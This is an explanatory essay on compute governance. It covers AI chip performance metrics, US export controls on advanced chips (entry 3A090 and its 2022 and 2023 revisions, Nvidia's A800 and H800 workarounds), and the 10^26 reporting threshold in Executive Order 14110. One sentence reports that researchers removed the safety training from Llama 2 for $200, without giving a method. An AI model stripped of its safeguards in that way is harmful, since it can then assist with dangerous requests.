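# Compute governance as joint work by hardware experts and policy analysts

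## Chips, training compute and export rules: what each profession brings

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development of artificial intelligence through the chips and computing power it needs. Governments already do this by subsidising chip factories, paying for researchers' computing time, asking developers to report very large projects, and requiring companies to get permission before shipping certain chips to certain countries. Export control has produced the most detailed rules so far, and the United States has written most of them.

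Under export rules, whether a company may ship a chip can depend on how many multiplications the chip performs per second. A lawyer who cannot read the datasheet cannot work that out, and a chip designer who can read it often does not know whether US law covers a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia. Writing a workable rule takes both kinds of knowledge, and few people have both.

### What an AI chip does and how to measure it

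*AI Chips* (Khan and Mann, 2020), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, uses "AI chips" to mean chips that sacrifice speed and efficiency on other calculations to gain them on AI calculations. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images and AI researchers adopted around 2010. In AI work, these chips repeatedly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. A modern AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and nearly all the computation needed to build or use the model consists of these multiply-and-add steps on its weights.

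Developers train a model by passing large amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights until its output improves. Running the finished model to answer a question or produce an image is called inference. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but models produce a great many answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by nineteen researchers, concludes that most AI computing goes to inference, citing estimates of 80 to 90 per cent from the chip designer Nvidia and 90 per cent from Amazon's cloud division. The same data-centre chips can usually do either job, so a seller can't easily know what a buyer will use them for.

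The amount of computation used to train a model is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. The speed of a chip or a cluster of chips is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. The two units are related in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second. If 10,000 H100s run at 30 per cent of that peak, a rate that Sastry and colleagues assume for a cost estimate, they need about 78 days to do that much computation, and 20,000 need 39. The training compute is the same in both cases, and it can't be worked out from the speed of a single chip. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports an estimate that about 40 per cent of the growth in training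 compute came from using more chips, 33 per cent from longer runs and only 27 per cent from faster chips.

A chip's usefulness also depends on how fast it can move data. NVIDIA's datasheet for the A100, the H100's predecessor, lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read and write its attached memory, of up to 2,039 gigabytes per second. At that rate the chip can fetch about one trillion 16-bit numbers a second, so it has to perform roughly 300 operations on each number to keep its arithmetic units busy. Training reuses numbers heavily and can come close to this. Generating text for a single user, one word at a time, reuses them very little, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed. Interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which chips exchange data with one another, matters most when thousands of them work on one model. The A100's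 is 600 gigabytes per second over NVIDIA's own link and 64 over a standard connection. A chip that is mediocre by one of these measures can still be very good for a particular job.

### Total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on commercial technology, boils a chip's speed down to one score, total processing performance or TPP:

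TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because, by industry convention, datasheets count each step as two operations, so in practice "2 × MacTOPS" is the figure printed on the datasheet. Bit length is the width of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

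At 16 bits the A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits it runs twice as fast, so the score is the same (624 × 8 = 4,992). At 64 bits it performs only 19.5 trillion operations a second, for a score of 1,248. When the scores differ, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires exporters to use the highest. They must also ignore the higher speeds that makers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros. Someone who uses the A100's sparse figure by mistake, or who multiplies the printed figure by 2 again, gets 9,984.

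The H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 990 × 16 = 15,840, a little over three times that of the A100. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* dates the A100 to 2020 and the H100 to 2022, so the increase took one product generation. The main threshold on the US control list is a TPP of 4,800, which the A100 exceeds by 4 per cent.

### How a US export control works

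BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and writes its rules into the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Act lets it skip the usual step of publishing a draft for comment. BIS has therefore issued many of the chip rules as interim final rules, which take legal effect before it has considered public comments. A rule may well be in force already by the time an engineer outside government finds a mistake in it.

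A company that wants to export A100s looks for them on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced chips fall under 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods rather than software or know-how. The entry gives a reason for control, a table of destinations, a list of exceptions and a technical description. Its paragraphs .a and .b, which date from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), cover two tiers of chips, and paragraph .c covers high-bandwidth memory. The A100 falls under .a because its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. Some slower chips also fall under .a because of their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip.

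The company then checks the destination. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters of these chips have since November 2026 needed a licence for three groups of countries and for five more countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion. One of the three groups consists of states under a US arms embargo and includes China, while the five additional countries include Malaysia and Singapore. This part of an entry can contain errors that have nothing to do with engineering. In January 2025 BIS published a version of 3A090 in which the first row of the destination table applied to everything except paragraph .a. A month later BIS corrected the row so that it applied to paragraph .a.

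Unlike a ban, a licence requirement lets a company apply for permission, and officials review the application under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial", they will refuse unless something unusual favours approval. Under "case-by-case review", they start without presuming either outcome. When the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China from the first policy to the second, the agency predicted 100 more applications a year, because companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal.

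Some licence requirements depend on what the goods are for or who is getting them. An end-use control applies when the exporter knows that the buyer will use an item for a particular purpose. The November 2026 rule created one for chips going into data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, and Morrison Foerster stress that it depends on the exporter's "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. An end-user control applies to particular buyers wherever they are. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country have needed a licence for advanced chips even at their offices elsewhere.

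The EAR cover some foreign-made goods, which surprises most newcomers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, so a chip designed in California can go from Taiwan to its buyer without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule can still bring that chip under US law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) applies US law to a foreign-made advanced computing item if it passes two tests, one about the product (broadly, what it is and whether American technology went into making it) and one about its destination. BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 but kept this provision's worldwide scope.

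### Why the list needs numbers

All of this starts with a classification that exporters normally make for themselves. The entry therefore has to describe something a compliance officer can establish before shipping, such as whether 312 × 16 exceeds 4,800. "Chips useful for training the most advanced models" would come closer to the government's concern, but usefulness depends on the software, the number of chips and the skill of the buyer, so two honest exporters could disagree about it.

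The definition of TPP gives up a good deal of realism to get a figure that different parties can agree on. It uses the theoretical peak, which no real training run sustains, and takes the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its own literature, so an exporter can look it up. Under the January 2026 policy on China, an independent American lab must also test a sample from each batch and confirm the TPP and the bandwidths before the chips ship. BIS counts memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth separately. A designer might have found a connection that counted as neither, but a note to the rule provides that any traffic between a chip and its memory that does not count as interconnect must count as memory.

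A foundry, the factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, has a harder problem, since it may not know how a finished chip will perform and its customer may have reasons to lie. Under a rule of January 2025, a foundry has to presume that an advanced processor falls under 3A090.a. It can overcome the presumption if a designer whom BIS trusts vouches for the chip's scores. It can also estimate the number of transistors itself, by multiplying the transistor density of its manufacturing process by the area of the chip. This tends to overstate the count, and if the result for the packaged chip is under 30 billion, the chip may pass. For close cases, the foundry can run standard verification software on the customer's design file. The legal question seems to be what a foundry can be expected to know, and engineering provides the measurements to answer it. In November 2026, BIS narrowed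 these routes for chips from designers it has not approved or authorised.

The list also includes a criterion that isn't numerical. Below a TPP of 4,800, 3A090 excludes chips that are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". An official can't measure this with an instrument and would have to read the sales brochures to check it.

A number can be easy to check and still measure the wrong thing. Before 2006, the US government rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", in millions of theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce abandoned this measure. The old formula gave similar ratings to cheap machines built from off-the-shelf processors and specialised vector supercomputers, which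 mattered far more to national security. Exporters could still apply the formula easily, but it no longer suited the way computers were designed.

### What engineers and lawyers can each supply

The technical experts are chip architects, who design processors, and machine-learning systems researchers, who work out how to run a model across thousands of them. They can say which property of a chip limits a given task, how easily a designer could lower one specification while leaving the chip almost as useful, and roughly when ordinary products will overtake a threshold. They are well placed to predict failures like that of the 2006 formula.

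Hardware experts are much less help when the question is who owes a duty to whom, as with the end-user control of November 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces its history. BIS first put the requirement in the part of the EAR that deals with end users. The AI Diffusion Rule then moved it, for the most powerful chips, into the part that deals with destinations, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. Exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied, which knowledge of chips could not tell them, and in 2026 BIS published guidance saying that it did.

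The other group includes the trade lawyers who advise companies on such questions, the licensing officers who decide applications, and the policy analysts who argue about what the controls should achieve. They know what an agency has the power to order, what counts as "knowledge", and how to word an exception narrowly enough that the rule still works. They cannot tell from the text whether 4,800 is a sensible threshold, or whether the threshold should be based on speed. BIS makes a similar division in its chip rules of February 2025 and January 2026, which both give one contact for general questions, in the Regulatory Policy Division, and another for technical questions about electronics.

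An export rule also depends on political judgements that neither hardware experts nor policy analysts can settle through their expertise. These include which country to treat as a rival and how much lost revenue for American chip makers is acceptable for a given delay to that rival's AI industry. Technical and legal advice can clarify the trade-offs.

### The early joint literature

Work that treated chips and policy together began to appear some years before the first big chip controls of October 2022. Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang with one of the first treatments, in 2018. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) based a policy proposal on a fact about chip manufacturing. CSET had identified photolithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, as a key constraint on China's ability to make leading-edge chips,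 and only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential ones. If so, American controls alone would not be enough, so Khan proposed coordinating export controls with allies.

Khan and Mann's April 2020 report explained what AI chips are and why advanced AI depends on them, and it expressly left the best targets for export controls to other papers. CSET also published a short version for policy readers, *Why AI Chips Matter*, which refers to the full report for technical detail. Splitting the work this way was sensible, though it leaves policy readers to take the engineering on trust.

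*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, from February 2024, has a wider subject, and export controls are only one of its examples. Its authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Institute for Law & AI and several universities, and included the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and the economist Diane Coyle. None listed a chip maker as an affiliation. The paper proposes building controls into the chips themselves, but it leaves most of the engineering open and calls the ideas "highly speculative". The authors also say they disagree widely about which of the policies they describe would be desirable.

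Their case begins with how much compute matters. The amount used to train notable models had doubled about every six months and grown 350-million-fold in 13 years, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more. Developers made up the difference with money, which suggests that they thought it well spent. The second step is that compute is easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI. Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs, and the finished model, like this:

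| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are judgements, and the argument behind each "high" for compute is worth having.

Large AI clusters are detectable because of their size and power use. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. But most large data centres hold ordinary computers, someone could hide an AI cluster underground, and finding the building does not reveal what is running inside it.

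Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm for free. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s, for example, and failed. Most AI developers rent their chips over a network, which complicates export control because the data-centre operator is best able to shut a user out and may be in a third country.

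The claim that compute is quantifiable holds better for hardware than for models. Anyone can count chips and read their specifications. It is harder to measure the compute used to train a particular model, and the paper acknowledges that the methods for doing so "are not yet fully standardized".

Concentration is the most striking of the four properties. In 2020 TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC relies on, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs. Concentration is also the property that export controls are most likely to erode. Cutting a country off from these suppliers gives it a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, and if it succeeds, the leverage disappears. The paper acknowledges this, but also notes the reply that China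 was working towards independence long before the controls.

They also acknowledge that compute does not track some harms. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took under 10^23 FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. Researchers spent $200 and used one GPU to remove the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2, whose weights were public. No rule about large clusters would have covered either project. Monitoring how people use computers also endangers privacy and commercial secrets, and it gives power to whoever does the monitoring. The authors would therefore confine the controls to industrial-scale AI hardware, which they estimate made up less than one per cent of high-end chips produced in 2022.

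The most serious objection to governing compute is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability, while cheaper chips keep reducing the price of that compute. Sastry and colleagues answer that as long as more compute keeps producing better models, the most capable ones will come from a few very large and visible projects. Watching the largest clusters is then the right approach if the danger comes mainly from the most advanced models. But if it comes from a fixed ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, the compute needed falls every year, and controls on compute can only delay the point at which many people have that ability.

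## The chip performance limits of October 2022 and their redesign in 2023

On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first broad US export controls on AI chips, together with controls on supercomputers and chip-making machinery. Its reasons were mainly military. It said China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, and to monitor its own citizens. A year later, BIS rewrote the chip limits because Nvidia had easily designed around one of their two thresholds.

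### The two-part test

The new entry, 3A090, covered a chip only if it reached both of two limits. The arithmetic limit was 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by their bit length, an early version of TPP. The communication limit was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting all the data the chip could send to and receive from other chips but not transfers to and from its volatile memory.

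Arithmetic speed largely determines how long a training run takes on a given number of chips. The communication limit exists because a large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so developers split it across many chips that must pass intermediate results to one another. A chip that calculates quickly but communicates slowly works well for tasks it can do alone, such as rendering a video game, but is much less useful for training a model across thousands of chips.

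Requiring both high arithmetic performance and fast data transfer separated data-centre processors from gaming ones fairly well. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in October 2022, scores about 5,285 for arithmetic, but it has no fast link to other cards and connects to the rest of the computer at 64 GB/s, so 3A090 did not cover it.

The limits seem to be based on the A100. Nvidia told investors in August 2022 that the government had just imposed a licence requirement on the A100, the H100 and any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip communication. The A100 scores 4,992, and Nvidia's link between A100s runs at exactly 600 GB/s. Limits set so close to one product restrict it effectively, but its maker can get under them with very small changes.

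### The A800 and the H800

By November 2022, Nvidia had a replacement for Chinese customers, the A800, which matched the A100's arithmetic speed but had a slower link of 400 GB/s. Including the standard connection, the total was 664 GB/s for the A100 and 464 GB/s for the A800. The rule restricted only chips that reached both limits, so it did not cover the A800 despite its score of 4,992. Nvidia also cut the H100's link from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s to make the H800, which likewise complied with the rule as written.

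The cut did little harm because of how developers connect chips. Nvidia's fast link joins the chips inside one server, typically eight. Data travels between servers over a separate, slower network, which gives each chip in Nvidia's A100 servers about 25 GB/s in each direction. In a common set-up, each group of servers trains a copy of the model on different data, and the groups then average their adjustments to the weights. The groups exchange these adjustments over the slower network, so the exchange takes about as long with A800s as with A100s.

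Traffic between chips inside a server is slower on the A800 than on the A100, but a rough calculation puts the added time at about 3 per cent. The calculation takes one layer of a model with the dimensions of GPT-3, split across eight chips. For each word or word fragment in the training data, every chip performs about 1.36 billion operations and sends about 172,000 bytes to its neighbours. At half its peak speed, either chip takes 8.7 microseconds to do the arithmetic. Sending the data takes 0.57 microseconds on the A100, whose link carries 300 GB/s each way, and 0.86 on the A800, whose link carries 200. Even if the chip stands idle while it sends, the total rises from about 9.3 microseconds on the A100 to 9.6 on the A800.

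The H800 loses more because its arithmetic is three times as fast, so waiting takes up a bigger share of the time. The same calculation gives a slowdown of about 15 per cent against the H100. But the H800 still finishes the step in 3.6 microseconds, more than two and a half times as fast as the A100, the chip that BIS had set out to keep from China.

These figures assume perfect links and a conventional model. Designs that exchange more data for each operation lose more performance, though engineers can recover some of the loss in software. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to manage communication, and they limited how many servers each piece of data could be sent to. Some of that work would have been necessary on H100s too.

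### Dropping the interconnect test

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a new version of 3A090, which took effect on 17 November. BIS explained that it had learned that some chips outside the original entry offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it. The A800 and H800 fit this description well.

The simplest fix was to delete the communication limit, a change that the law firm Baker McKenzie lists among the main substantive ones. When someone asked how to calculate the transfer rate, BIS replied that it was keeping this measure in the revised 3A090, but the revised entry does not contain it. A transfer-rate test, set at 150 GB/s, remains only in 3A991, a much weaker entry for less powerful chips.

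With the communication limit gone, a score of 4,800 was enough by itself, and the A800 and H800 both needed a licence.

### A clearer way to count

BIS also replaced the 2022 arithmetic score with TPP. The old definition had caused a lot of trouble. Thea Kendler, the official in charge of export administration, said at a public briefing on the 2022 rule that people had already sent in more than 100 questions (Kendler 2022). One commenter complained that only a small group with expertise in both the export regulations and semiconductors could fully understand the rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation.

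The 2022 rule did not define "operations", a word that, as another commenter pointed out, has no consistent meaning in the industry. Bit length was also a problem, because the rule's notes took it from the longest number going into *or coming out of* an operation. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. Read literally, the notes made this a 32-bit operation, which gives the A100 a score of 9,984 and brings a chip half as fast up to the limit. Yet the same notes gave 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits as an example of a chip exactly at 4,800. The 2023 definition counts only multiply-and-add steps and takes the bit length from the numbers being multiplied, so the A100 scores 4,992 however the rule is read.

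### Performance density

A buyer can get around a limit on each chip's speed by ordering more of a slower chip. BIS added a limit on performance density to stop buyers from combining many small data-centre chips into something as powerful as the restricted ones.

The A100 covers 826 square millimetres, so its density (TPP divided by area) is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. If a designer cut that chip into three equal parts and sold each separately, each part would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would also have a third of the area, so the density would still be 6.0. The 2023 rule treats a data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 the same as one with a TPP above 4,800.

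If the designer splits the A100 into four chips, each scores 1,248 and is exempt from the density test, which applies only to chips that score at least 1,600. The buyer then has to connect, power and cool four times as many chips. BIS could have set the threshold lower, but the rule would then have covered more ordinary chips.

A designer can also lower the density by using more silicon for the same work. The definition makes that expensive because it counts only the area of logic chips made with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon surface and are used by all leading-edge factories. Without this condition, a company could attach a large piece of cheap, older silicon to a fast chip and claim a low density.

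Between the most powerful chips (paragraph .a) and the uncontrolled ones, BIS created a middle band (paragraph .b). The two measures combine like this for data-centre chips:

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | .a | .a | .a | .a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Outside | .b | .b | .a |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Outside | Outside | .b | .a |
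| Below 1,600 | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The table also shows the highest-scoring chip a company could sell without any formality. A chip scoring 2,400 would need a density below 1.6, and therefore more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. Current lithography machines print at most about 858 in one exposure. A chip scoring just under 2,400 needs only about 750. In practice, a chip made from a single piece of silicon is therefore limited to a little under half the A100's score, and Nvidia later designed its H20 to stay within that limit.

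For chips in the .b band, BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter with a purchase order from a customer in China tells BIS about the sale, and BIS and other agencies have 25 days to object. If they don't, the exporter can ship, though not to military users. Since the agencies can refuse, this is closer to a quick licence than a notification. BIS expected the new rule to lead to about 3,000 notifications a year and only 200 licence applications.

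### Working real chips through both tests

The figures below come from Nvidia's published specifications. Area is for the whole chip, and "links" is the total for the standard connection and Nvidia's own, if the chip has one.

| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Links (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule, for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 664 | Licence | Licence |
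| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 464 | Outside | Licence |
| H800 | 15,840 | 814 | 19.5 | 528 | Outside | Licence |
| L4 | 1,940 | 295 | 6.6 | 64 | Outside | Licence |
| A30 | 2,640 | 826 | 3.2 | 264 | Outside | Notification |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 64 | Outside | Notification |

The L4 is a small 72-watt card that data centres use for video and for running trained models. Its datasheet lists 485 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but according to a footnote that figure assumes sparsity. The exporter therefore has to halve it to 242.5 and multiply by 8, the bit length, which gives a score of 1,940. This is well under half the A100's score, and the L4 needs a licence only because of its density.

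The A30 uses the same silicon as the A100 with part of it switched off. The disabled part still counts towards the area, which lowers the density to 3.2 and puts the A30 in the .b band. The A30 therefore faces a lighter requirement than the L4 despite its higher total performance. This makes sense if the aim is to stop buyers from building clusters out of small, efficient chips, though it is odd if the aim is to restrict fast ones.

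The table includes the RTX 4090 because BIS had deleted the communication limit from 3A090. That limit had excluded gaming cards, whose links are slow, so BIS needed another way to recognise them.

### "Designed or marketed for use in datacenters"

BIS wanted to avoid controlling more and more consumer products as they became faster, so it added a note to the entry. The note exempts from 3A090 any chip that scores below 4,800 and is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". A gaming chip that scores 4,800 or more is controlled, but it qualifies for the notification procedure however high it scores. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described this as a notification requirement for a small number of high-end gaming chips.

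This condition is hard for an engineer to apply because it depends on a company's intentions and how it sells the chip, which are not properties of the chip itself. Nvidia makes the L4 from the same chip design as the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card. The gaming card is faster, scoring about 2,560 at a density of 8.7, yet it needs no licence under 3A090, while the L4 scores 1,940 and needs one. The two cards differ in memory and cooling, but judging by the processor alone, there would be more reason to control the gaming card.

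Because of the "or" in "designed or marketed", a chip designed for games can lose its exemption if someone markets it for data centres. Engineers can't rule this out when they finish the design, and it isn't clear whether a reseller's advertisement would count as marketing. But a buyer who installs gaming cards in a data centre doesn't change how they were designed or marketed.

Trade lawyers are more used to this kind of test. Export rules have long covered goods "specially designed" for some purpose, and lawyers know how to argue over that term using contracts, brochures and design records. One commenter on the 2022 rule had asked BIS to replace "specially designed" with technical parameters in the new entries. BIS refused, saying it needed the term to define the scope of the control. But in the same document, it asked the public how its new phrase could define more specifically which chips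 are not designed or marketed for data centres.

BIS also asked whether engineers could remove the need to ask about purpose. A maker might build a product containing up to 256 AI chips, for example, that communicate quickly among themselves but are limited to 1 GB/s in at least one direction when communicating with anything outside. Each chip would carry a secret key in tamper-proof hardware and use it to recognise the others in its set. BIS suggested that it could exempt such products because they would be no use for training the largest models. This would be a much stricter form of the interconnect limit. By comparison, the A800 could exchange 400 GB/s with neighbouring chips, and any number of A800s could join a cluster.

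### Who influenced the new limits

BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule and answered them under 78 headings, without naming the commenters. Six of those headings concern 3A090. Under these six, commenters asked how to calculate the scores, what counts as an operation and how the entry fits with older ones. In BIS's summary of these comments, no commenter proposes a density measure or asks BIS to drop the interconnect limit.

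The wording of TPP is the clearest evidence that technical specialists changed the text of the rule. BIS accepted that the old calculation was ambiguous and said it worked closely on the new technical note with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, one of the bodies through which it consults industry. The two had first considered writing a practical guide to the old calculation, but BIS then decided to simplify the calculation instead.

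The evidence is weaker for the limits themselves. BIS wrote that it had "engaged extensively" with its advisory committees to revise the parameters of 3A090. Those discussions probably covered performance density, but BIS did not disclose what the committees recommended or who suggested the threshold of 5.92. It credited its knowledge of the gaps in the 2022 rule to press and other open sources, public comments and the intelligence community together. Even if an outside analyst had rightly called for closing the A800 gap, that wouldn't be evidence of influence, because officials could also read Nvidia's specifications.

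BIS had consulted the same committees before October 2022 and still adopted the interconnect limit. It explained that national security required it to act quickly, and that it had used an interim final rule because it expected some unintended effects. It is not publicly known whether anyone on the committees warned that a chip maker could stay under the limit by slowing the links.

### Limits that keep moving

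Designing a new processor usually takes several years, but the first version of 3A090 lasted about thirteen months. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg relayed press reports that BIS would update the rules at least once a year. A chip maker can reasonably object that it cannot design for limits that may change before the chip is ready, and that foreign customers will prefer a supplier whose products are less likely to become illegal. Commenters on the 2022 rule asked for more consultation beforehand and more time before new rules took effect, and one warned that foreign companies would design American components out of their products.

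BIS agreed that longer notice reduces confusion, and it delayed most of the 2023 changes by 30 days. But it argued that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stock up on the equipment and parts the rule was meant to deny them. It also promised to keep reviewing numerical limits, as commenters had demanded, because the Export Control Reform Act requires continuing evaluation. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line so that China could still use it for AI, she would control it the very next day.

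The A800 weakens the industry's objection somewhat. Nvidia had it on sale within weeks of the rule, because slowing the links on an existing chip is much quicker than designing a new one. It adapted to the 2023 limits almost as fast, and by the end of that year it was offering Chinese gamers the RTX 4090 D, with about 11 per cent fewer processing cores and a TPP of roughly 4,700. The objection is much stronger for a company planning a new architecture, because it can't know what the limit will be when the chip comes out. Raimondo's warning added to this uncertainty, since it meant that a company could comply with the published limit and still have its chip restricted.

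The government can also leave the limits in 3A090 alone and change how officials review license applications, as it did in January 2026. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip for China had to have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, a measure that the 2022 and 2023 limits had not used. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the United States also raised tariffs at the same time on semiconductors with the same performance thresholds. The review thresholds gave engineers a second set of numbers to design for, but a chip that met them could still be refused a license.

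## The 10^26 reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order

The chip limits of 2022 and 2023 apply to hardware regardless of how its owner uses it. On 30 October 2023, two weeks after BIS announced the revised limits, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set reporting thresholds for the computation used to train a model and for the size of computing clusters. Companies had to determine whether they exceeded either threshold and, if so, report it to the Commerce Department, but they didn't need permission.

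### The order's three thresholds

The order's main concern was "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that could seriously endanger security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A company can't tell whether a model fits this description until it has trained and tested it. The order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to work out technical conditions that would be easier to check, and it supplied temporary ones to use until then. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gives these:

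| What a company had to report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 operations to train it |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations to train it |
| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, in a single data centre with network links of over 100 gigabits per second |

The order let the Commerce Department start collecting reports before it had settled the technical conditions, and change those conditions later without a new order. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The order used the same figures in a provision on foreign customers of American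 cloud companies.

Journalists sometimes confused the model thresholds, which are total numbers of operations, with the cluster threshold, which is a speed. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* describes the model threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a speed that would take about 100 billion H100s.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of training runs at the thresholds in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). He assumed that an H100 chip performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second at its peak and that a good team gets 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours, or $69 million at $2 an hour. He added 50 per cent for failed runs and other mishaps, which brought the total to $104 million. Very few companies had spent that much on one training run. At the same prices,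 the biological threshold of 10^23 comes to about $100,000, which a university laboratory could afford. The order did not say how much of the data had to be biological for the lower threshold to apply.

### Who chose the numbers

The order doesn't explain its figures, and it isn't publicly known who proposed them. A threshold close to the main one had been under discussion for some months before the order. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discussed a compute-based definition and estimated that the computing alone for a model that met it would cost nearly $100 million or more, about what Clark later calculated for 10^26.

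The 10^26 figure appeared in Senate testimony on 19 September 2023, six weeks before the order. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Jeff Alstott (2023) suggested security requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before". He also recommended that owners report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips. Alstott was an information scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and had earlier worked on technology at the White House.

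RAND helped with the drafting, although accounts differ on how much. A letter to RAND from the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) cites Politico's reporting that Alstott and his colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the thresholds. According to the letter, a RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter is partisan, and much of it is about alleged censorship, but RAND's role in the drafting does not seem to be in dispute.

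None of this establishes that RAND chose 10^26. The order's cluster threshold also differs from Alstott's suggestion, since 10,000 H100s perform about 10^19 operations per second at 16-bit precision, a tenth of the order's figure. The origins of the biological threshold and the networking figure are even less clear.

### Counting the chips in a cluster

To apply the cluster threshold, a company has to divide 10^20 by the speed of one chip. Nvidia publishes several speeds for the H100: about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, and twice as much in each case with sparsity. The number of H100s in a reportable cluster therefore depends on which speed the company uses:

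| Precision | Without sparsity | With sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit | 50,500 | 25,300 |

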